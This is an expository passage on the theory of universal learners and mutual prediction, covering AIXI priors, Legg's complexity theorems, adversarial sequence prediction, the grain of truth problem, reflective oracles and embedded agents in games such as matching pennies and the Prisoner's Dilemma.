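Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of rounds. This prior treats the agent's actions as if a random string had scrambled them before they reached the environment. Every action then has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how its program breaks ties. If the tie-breaking rule is "choose C", a predictor can forecast every move in those rounds without any data.

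But a predictor can't assume the prior will be so easy to interpret. Leike and Hutter call both priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal requires that programs for an ordinary reference computer need only a few extra bits to run on the computer that defines the prior, but even a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs only seven extra bits.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to sets of environments that don't include the agent's own mixture. One exception is when AIXI maximizes only the next reward. The threat of hell then has no effect, and AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences. Deliberate exploration can also overcome a bad prior. An agent called BayesExp explores this way, and its performance approaches the best possible on average whatever its prior, but it has to take actions that it expects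 to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cole Wyeth, who researches AIXI, accepts in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that an agent with sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never discover its mistake, but he expects agents with reasonable priors to end up agreeing in practice. The error bound supports this for learners that only watch, since a different universal prior adds only a constant to the number of errors. Leike and Hutter's result shows that agreement between agents that act also depends on how much they explore.

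### How general can a short program be?

Two theorems in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) limit the hope that the most capable learners have short, elegant programs that a predictor could analyse completely. Legg considers programs that read the beginning of a sequence of bits and guess the next bit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, however long that takes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program that does the same job.

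His first theorem states that a program that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n. A learner's diagonal opponent is only a few bits longer than the learner, and the learner mispredicts every symbol it outputs. So a 500-bit learner can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000, because it fails on one whose complexity is only slightly more than 500 bits.

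Such powerful learners exist. Legg's learner stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce an endless sequence. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough symbols, then predicts with one whose output matches the data. For n = 1,000, the learner needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. But no general method can calculate the number it has to store.

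The second theorem states that any sound proof system has a limit m such that, for n above m, nobody can prove in it that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such programs exist. If there were such a proof for some large n, a short search program could go through all proofs in order and output the first program proved to be such a learner. The search program would only have to contain the proof system's rules and the number n, which takes about log n bits. It would therefore be a short description of such a learner, which contradicts the first theorem, because that theorem implies that these learners have no description much shorter than n bits.

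Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of proof system and computer. That is about 125 characters of text, so the limit applies even to learners much smaller than most ordinary programs.

But Legg's theorems concern learners that can handle every sequence up to some complexity, including those that take an extremely long time to compute. This makes the theorems less important for prediction than they first appear. Legg also shows that one fixed, short program learns every sequence whose first n symbols take fewer than 2^n steps to generate for all large enough n, however complex the sequence is. A much faster-growing limit would also work. So a simple learner can provably learn anything that an opponent is likely to compute in practice.

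The second theorem rules out a proof of the general claim about everything such a learner would eventually learn. A predictor that knows the history can still prove what the learner will do next, since a completed run of the program amounts to a proof.

### Learning what one can bound

Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, connect what a learner can learn to what it can prove. A computable version of Solomonoff's learner must limit how long it waits for each candidate program, because some never produce another symbol. Their learner sets these limits by searching for proofs.

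At step n, the learner has gone through the first n theorems of its proof system. Some of these state that a particular function is total, meaning its calculation finishes for every input. The learner computes each of these functions at n and takes the largest value as its time limit. It then runs every program of up to n bits for that long. It discards programs that make a wrong prediction and suspends those that run out of time. A suspended program can return when the limit has grown, but each return halves its weight.

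Zimmermann and Cremers prove that this learner succeeds on a sequence if its proof system can show that some function is total, and that function is an upper limit on the running time of a program that generates the sequence. They call this the generator-predictor theorem. Stronger axioms therefore allow more learning:

| Axioms | Functions provably total | What the learner can miss |
|---|---|---|
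| RCA₀, a weak system | Exactly the primitive recursive functions, roughly those computable with loops whose length is fixed in advance | A sequence that takes as long to generate as the Ackermann function, which grows faster than all of these |
| Peano Arithmetic | Also the Ackermann function and some that grow much faster | A sequence that takes as long to generate as the Goodstein function, which grows faster still |

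A predictor that reads the axioms in such a learner's code can therefore tell which opponents the learner is certain to learn eventually. Weak axioms are enough in an ordinary game. A player who has to move within a fixed time each round produces a sequence that Zimmermann and Cremers call synchronous, meaning that the time needed to generate n symbols grows at most in proportion to n. The function n² is then a sufficient limit, and even RCA₀ can prove that this function is total.

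However, a predictor that uses the same axioms as the learner can't prove that the learner always finishes its calculations. If the axioms proved that the learner's time limit, g(n), is total, they would also prove that g(n) + 1 is total. The learner would eventually find that proof, and from then on g(n) would have to be at least g(n) + 1, which is impossible. A predictor with stronger axioms could prove that the learner always finishes, just as an agent using set theory can trust a predictor that uses Peano Arithmetic.

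### Does the predictor need the next move?

Real learners are far from universal. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) called the practical methods derived from universal learning up to that time "a mere shadow" of the theory. His theorems about extremely general learners are therefore less important, but predicting a learner's actions still depends on its data. The learner in the example above has only four hypotheses, and a predictor still can't forecast its move without knowing the history.

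A more useful reply is to stop the learner from learning and study the frozen program. This program contains whatever it has learned from its data, so a predictor with a copy can run it on any number of inputs. The frozen four-hypothesis learner is just four probabilities and a planning rule. A frozen neural network is still hard to read, and tests on some inputs don't prove what it will do on others. The predictor also has to know that its opponent will play with the same frozen copy. A language model keeps adapting to its input text even if its weights never change, so the predictor needs that text too.

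A predictor can sometimes use a learning guarantee to choose a strategy without forecasting individual moves. Suppose two players choose left or right in each of 10,000 rounds, and both score only when their choices match. One player is a learner that guesses the other's next choice and makes the same one. If the learner's prior gives a weight of 1/1,024 to "the other player always chooses left", a predictor that always chooses left can be sure of at most ten mismatches, and therefore at least 9,990 matches, even though it doesn't know when the mismatches will happen.

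In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner can forecast accurately without discovering that cooperation pays. Suppose the predictor plays tit for tat, expecting the learner to make this discovery. If the learner defects in every round, the predictor defects in every round after the first. The learner can forecast these defections perfectly and never find out what would have happened if it had cooperated, and both players get 1 point per round from then on. A guarantee about forecasts is therefore sufficient when the learner's best move depends only on what the other player will do next, but when it depends on how the other player would respond to a change, the predictor also needs to know that the learner will explore.

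### Simple code that becomes opaque

Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a forum post of 2025, argues that elegant learning code doesn't stay elegant in operation. He believes that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that as it learns and modifies itself, it will eventually look like noise. He calls the argument intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support, and gives several reasons for it:

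- Neural networks become extremely complicated as they learn, although the algorithm that trains a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) is fairly simple.
- Legg's first theorem requires very powerful learners to be complex. Wyeth applies this to the trained language model, which can learn new things from its prompt, and not to the short program that trained it.
- A perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a form of compression, a mind full of knowledge should look like noise from outside.
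- Blum's speedup theorem shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm. A commenter explained that, in a typical proof, the faster algorithms gain time by storing more answers that no general method could compute.

Wyeth, whose concern is AI safety, doubts that starting from a short program makes a system safer once the system has become unreadable. He thinks what the system is optimising matters more. He still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to somewhat more elegant and much safer algorithms.

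One commenter objected that learners don't have to become black boxes. Some kinds of program can be added together and broken down into simpler parts, much as a function can be broken down into a series, and these programs could keep much of their structure as they learn. The commenter conceded that a transparent structure doesn't guarantee transparent behaviour, since even very simple systems can behave unpredictably.

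Another commenter pointed out that understanding a design can rule out particular failures. For example, if an agent's probabilities have strict limits, nobody can manipulate it by promising an enormous reward with a tiny probability. This kind of forecast is also useful because it holds whatever the agent has learned. But it rules out only one kind of mistake, and the commenter agreed that safety requires ruling out all of them.

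A third commenter questioned whether reading source code was ever a realistic way to find out what an intelligent system knows. Writing facts such as "tires are usually black" into the code would make it impossibly complicated. If the system has to learn them instead, the code can be simple and readable, but GPT-3, an early large language model, also had a simple, readable learning algorithm, and people commonly describe the model as inscrutable.

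This last point supports Wyeth's conclusion without his mathematics, which is the weaker part of his case. Legg's theorem shows that learners must be complex only if they can predict sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute, so it doesn't explain why a language model trained on ordinary text is complicated. And although a compressed program may look like noise, a predictor can still discover its exact behaviour by running it. A predictor can avoid running the loop in Q because the loop's visible structure lets it prove that the loop ends with C. If learning leaves no structure that a proof could use, the predictor may have to run the whole program on the same history that the learner has seen.

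## Two learners that try to predict each other

Predicting a learner gets harder when the learner is also trying to predict the predictor. The standard example is the game matching pennies. In each round, two players each show heads (H) or tails (T) without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the other player, the evader, wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets 0.

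### Two players who count

Suppose both players learn by counting. Each expects the other to play its more frequent choice so far, or heads if there is a tie. The predictor plays what it expects, and the evader plays the opposite of what it expects.

| Round | Predictor expects and plays | Evader expects | Evader plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | T | Evader |
| 2 | T | H | T | Predictor |
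| 3 | T | H | T | Predictor |
| 4 | T | T | H | Evader |
| 5 | T | T | H | Evader |
| 6 | T | T | H | Evader |
| 7 | H | T | H | Predictor |
| 8 | H | T | H | Predictor |
| 9 | H | T | H | Predictor |
| 10 | H | T | H | Predictor |

The evader wins the next five rounds, the predictor wins the six after that, and so on, with each winning streak one round longer than the last. Each player wins about half the rounds in the long run, but its forecasts are wrong for longer and longer stretches. This happens because a majority built up over many rounds takes many rounds to reverse.

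Suppose the evader has the predictor's source code. It can run the counting rule on their shared history, find the predictor's next move, and play the opposite. It wins every round by playing T, H, T, H and so on. But a predictor that has this evader's code can run it, including its copy of the counting rule, and win every round instead. A player wins if it can simulate the other, but the two can't simulate each other.

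### Predictors and evaders with time limits

Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, shows that a player with enough computing power can win without seeing any source code. He extends a result of Legg's about sequences to opponents that react to the forecasts. Let f(n) be any computable time limit that grows with n, and consider all evaders that, from some round on, produce their first n moves in fewer than f(n) steps. Hibbard constructs a single predictor that eventually forecasts every move of every such evader. After n rounds, it works like this:

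1. It lists all evader programs of up to n bits.
2. It runs each of them on its own past moves for up to f(n + 1) steps.
3. It keeps the programs that have produced n + 1 moves, the first n of which match what the evader actually did.
4. It takes the first remaining program in a fixed order, such as shortest first, and predicts that program's next move.

Once n is large enough, the evader's real program is on the list and always passes the test in step 3. Each program ahead of it in the order can cause at most one more wrong forecast, because after that its moves no longer match the evader's. Only finitely many programs are ahead of it, so the errors eventually stop.

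An evader can use the same method to forecast the predictor's move and then play the opposite. So either side can win every round from some point on, if it has enough computing power to simulate all possible opponents. After 100 rounds, that means running about 2.5 × 10^30 programs, each for as long as the time limit allows. Hibbard proves that such a large advantage in computing power is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. A player with the opponent's source code would have to run only one program, so it would need only slightly more time than the opponent, as the diagonal opponent does.

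Hibbard's result gives forecasts of single moves, but it doesn't establish when they become reliable. The exception is a player that tosses a fair coin and so wins half the rounds against any opponent. A pseudorandom generator doesn't offer the same protection, because an opponent with enough computing power can work out its pattern.

Hibbard also ran experiments with two players that used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. A player's table grew after each win and shrank after each loss. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually got all the memory and kept it, unless the players made random moves often enough. Hibbard takes this as evidence of an arms race even between modest programs. But the rules gave winners more memory, so the experiments don't show that such a race would start without that rule.

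### Beliefs that contain the truth

Hibbard's result doesn't cover players of equal power. The usual prediction for them is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round of matching pennies is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. At that equilibrium, no forecast of a player's move can be right more than half the time.

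In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that learners can reach an approximate equilibrium on their own. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out the conditions:

- The players repeat the same game forever, see all of each other's moves, and know their own payoffs.
- Each player is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for each strategy the others might use, updates these probabilities as it observes their moves, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs.
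- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. (A slightly weaker condition is enough.)

Under these conditions, the players' forecasts converge to the true probabilities. For any ε above zero, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The theorem uses only observed play and guarantees only convergence. If the opponent ends up choosing between two moves with equal probability, a perfect forecast still gives each move a 50% chance.

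Kalai and Lehrer's own example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy on the players' list cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The list also includes the strategy with no fixed round, which defects only if the opponent does. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy on the list. If a player is almost sure that its opponent will start defecting in round 10, it does best to start in round 9. The players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

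But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the list can't include tit for tat, because then the best response would no longer be on it.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to get

Adding the missing strategy to the list doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose player 1's best response isn't on player 2's list, so player 2 adds it. This changes player 2's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may not be on player 1's list. If player 1 then adds that strategy, player 1's best response may change too, and so on. The counting rule, the evader that simulates it, and the predictor that simulates that evader are the start of such a series.

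Listing every possible strategy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and a player can't give each one a positive probability. The players need a countable list that contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategies on the list the others are using. Finding a large list of this kind is called the grain of truth problem.

John Nachbar proved in papers of 1997 and 2005 that no list can have four attractive properties at once. His result applies to repeated games like matching pennies, in which no move is always at least as good as the others and a player does better by responding to a known move than by moving first. As Wyeth and colleagues describe them, the properties are:

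- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy on the list, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy on the list.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomises, the list contains a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** the list always contains a strategy that is close to a best response.

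For matching pennies, the conflict between them looks roughly like this:

1. Let S be the predictor's strategy. By purity, the list contains a deterministic strategy S′ that always makes a move S might well have made.
2. By symmetry, it also contains an evader that always plays the opposite of S′.
3. By learnability, the predictor learns to forecast this evader's moves.
4. A strategy close to a best response would now match the evader nearly every time. But S still has a substantial chance of making the same move as S′, which always loses, so S isn't close to a best response.

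The evader in step 2 is a diagonal opponent. It only has to be one of the strategies the predictor considers possible, and it doesn't have to read the predictor's code.

Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young published a different impossibility result in 2001. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. The random amounts make the probability of an exact tie zero, so neither player randomises. If both learned to predict each other, the player about to lose would foresee it and switch. Foster and Young conclude that, with probability 1, the players don't learn to predict each other and don't reach a Nash equilibrium.

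Both results concern players who learn from observed play, and neither depends on a shortage of computing power.

### AIXI in a world with AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, doesn't have a grain of truth if its world contains another AIXI. Its prior covers all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that keep rising towards the true value. Meulemans and colleagues note that no program can approximate AIXI's behaviour this way. An environment that contains another AIXI is therefore not in the prior, and the usual guarantee that AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth doesn't apply.

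AIXItl, the computable variant, has a similar limitation. It takes far longer per round than any of the programs it considers, so none of them has time to simulate a copy of AIXItl.

More powerful agents have the same difficulty predicting each other. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will halt, and an agent with one can predict any ordinary program. But the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), summarizing work by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, explained that such an agent can't always predict another agent with the same oracle, because the other agent could find out the forecast and do the opposite.

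### An oracle that can answer at random

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question names a program T, an input x and a probability p, and asks whether T outputs 1 with a probability above p when it runs on x with access to the oracle. For programs that always output 0 or 1, the rules are:

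1. If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
2. If the probability is below p, the oracle answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

If T sometimes runs forever, its probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The oracle can then assign the missing probability to either output.

Rule 3 makes the oracle possible. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer either way would be false. If the oracle answered yes 60% of the time, the program would output 1 only 40% of the time, and rule 2 would require the oracle to answer no every time, which contradicts the 60%. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with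 a probability of exactly 50%, and rule 3 allows a random answer in that case.

A logical inductor's forecast for a diagonal opponent also approaches 50%, even though that opponent's move is already determined. The contrarian program's move is random because it depends on the oracle's random answer.

An agent can use the oracle to forecast another program's output. It asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, then whether that probability is above 3/4 (if yes) or 1/4 (if no), and so on. Each answer halves the range in which the probability can lie.

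The agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions, A and B. Suppose their expected values are V(A) and V(B), on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. It takes action A if the answer is yes, and B otherwise. For example, if the predictor in matching pennies expects heads with a probability of 70%, playing heads is worth 0.7 and playing tails is worth 0.3. The formula gives 0.7, so the oracle answers yes and the predictor plays heads.

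If the two actions are worth the same, the formula gives exactly 1/2 and the oracle can answer at random. Suppose two players know each other's programs and both choose this way in a single round of matching pennies. If the evader were more likely to play heads, the predictor would certainly play heads, so the evader would certainly play tails, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every other bias. Both players therefore choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium, although neither program contains an instruction to toss a coin.

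Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist, using a fixed-point theorem. Logical inductors rely on a similar theorem to find their prices.

### A list that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take the class of all environments that a program with access to a particular reflective oracle can simulate. It includes every ordinary computable environment.
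2. Give each of these environments a positive prior probability. A program with access to the oracle can also compute forecasts from this prior.
3. Such a program can therefore compute a best response as well, by comparing the values of actions as described above.
4. So an environment that contains Bayesian agents of this kind is itself in the class, and these agents give each other positive probability.

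*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives full proofs of the results for several agents, which depend on what the agents know. If the agents know the environment and each other's strategies, there is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, even in situations that never arise. This is close to reading source code, because the construction gives each program a description of the others. The construction determines the exact probability of every action, so an action can be predicted with certainty only if the agent doesn't randomise.

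If agents have to learn what game they are playing, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies where the predictor repeats H, H, T forever and the evader always plays H. The predictor wins two thirds of the rounds, but it could win all of them by always playing H. The evader could also win every round by repeating T, T, H. Neither changes its strategy, because each has a dogmatic prior that makes any deviation look disastrous.

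Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. It therefore tries actions that it would reject if it relied only on its best guess. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use this method, the probability that any given agent is within ε of a best response converges to 1. The agents learn only from observed play. The result is about convergence and doesn't cover single actions or how well the agents would respond in situations that they never encounter.

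### What "arbitrarily closely" means

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, extended this work and corrected parts of it. The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to agents with reflective oracles, but didn't fully prove it. Wyeth and colleagues proved it for Bayesian players in a known repeated game, and showed that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

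This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the list of strategies violates their assumptions. It lacks Nachbar's purity property. The programs on the list can be numbered, and one contrary strategy asks the oracle in round t what program t would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is some program t, so the contrary strategy never matches its move in round t. Foster and Young's argument fails because the list is countable, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs. The oracle also has freedom in how it handles programs that run forever, which lets it adjust the players' beliefs until heads and tails are worth exactly the same.

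Both papers claim that computers can approximate their solutions "arbitrarily closely". This is weaker than it sounds because some reflective oracles are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. In contrast, a program that can approximate a number to any requested precision will, if asked for an answer within 0.01, eventually stop and give one.

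The algorithm for finding a reflective oracle shows why. At stage k, it assigns answers to the first k questions on a list of all possible questions, with probabilities in steps of 1/2^k. It checks the answers by running the programs for k steps each. If they are consistent, it moves on to stage k + 1, where it can change the earlier answers only slightly. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and tries different answers. It returns to each stage only finitely often, so every answer eventually converges. But at any given time, a program that has not yet finished might still force the algorithm to go back. The search is also enormous, with about 10^30 ways to answer the first ten questions.

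An agent that stops the search early and uses the result is an ordinary program with a limited running time, so a diagonal opponent with more time can still defeat it.

All players also have to use the same reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify outside special cases, such as members of a common culture. For example, suppose two players both win if their coins match. One reflective oracle might lead both to choose heads, and another might lead both to choose tails. Either oracle is consistent, but the players would lose if one used the first and the other used the second.

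### Agents that predict themselves

The agents described so far treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. Meulemans and colleagues study embedded agents, which predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis in an embedded agent's prior describes a whole universe, including the agent. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, just as it does when it observes something.

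This matters when another player is similar to the agent. Suppose an agent about to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma thinks there is a 60% chance that its opponent is an exact copy, which will make the same move. If the opponent is not a copy, the agent thinks it will cooperate with 50% probability whatever the agent does.

| Agent's move | Chance that the opponent cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
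| C | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% | 2.4 |
| D | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 1.8 |

The embedded agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever it thinks the chance that the opponent is a copy is above 3/7 (about 43%). An agent that ignored the evidence from its own choice would put the chance that the opponent cooperates at 50% in both rows, and would defect.

This way of choosing follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most glad to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it fits current AI models, which predict actions and observations together.

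They also argue that an agent with a Solomonoff-type prior has a reason to expect similarity before it has observed anything. A universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run two unrelated programs, so the prior gives it more weight. They prove that this prior always creates some statistical connection between the agent's strategy and its environment, but the connection may be too weak to justify cooperating, which in the example requires a probability above 43%.

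An embedded agent also needs a grain of truth, which now includes assigning positive probability to the universe that contains its own decision process. Meulemans and colleagues provide this in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to embedded agents, and they introduce the reflective universal inductor and prove that it exists. This inductor is a predictor that can forecast universes whose agents use that same predictor.

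With a grain of truth, an embedded agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities of its own and others' actions. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that such agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. These equilibria can include mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The agents need only observe play and don't need source code, but their forecasts don't prove that any particular action will occur.

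The word "subjective" matters because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues require every possible history to have a positive probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. This avoids the division by zero that is a problem for logical inductors. An agent can meet the requirement by giving some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random. But if the agent is nearly certain that it will defect, most of the remaining probability that it cooperates might come from that random universe, where its own move is no evidence about anyone else's. It would then expect no benefit from cooperating and keep defecting, even against a copy of itself that would have cooperated if it had.

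Similarity inferred from behaviour is also easier to fake than a proof. An opponent could act like the agent for a thousand rounds and then defect in the most important one. An embedded agent that had come to believe the two were similar would cooperate in that round and get 0. DupocBot would cooperate only after proving from the opponent's code that the opponent would cooperate in that round.
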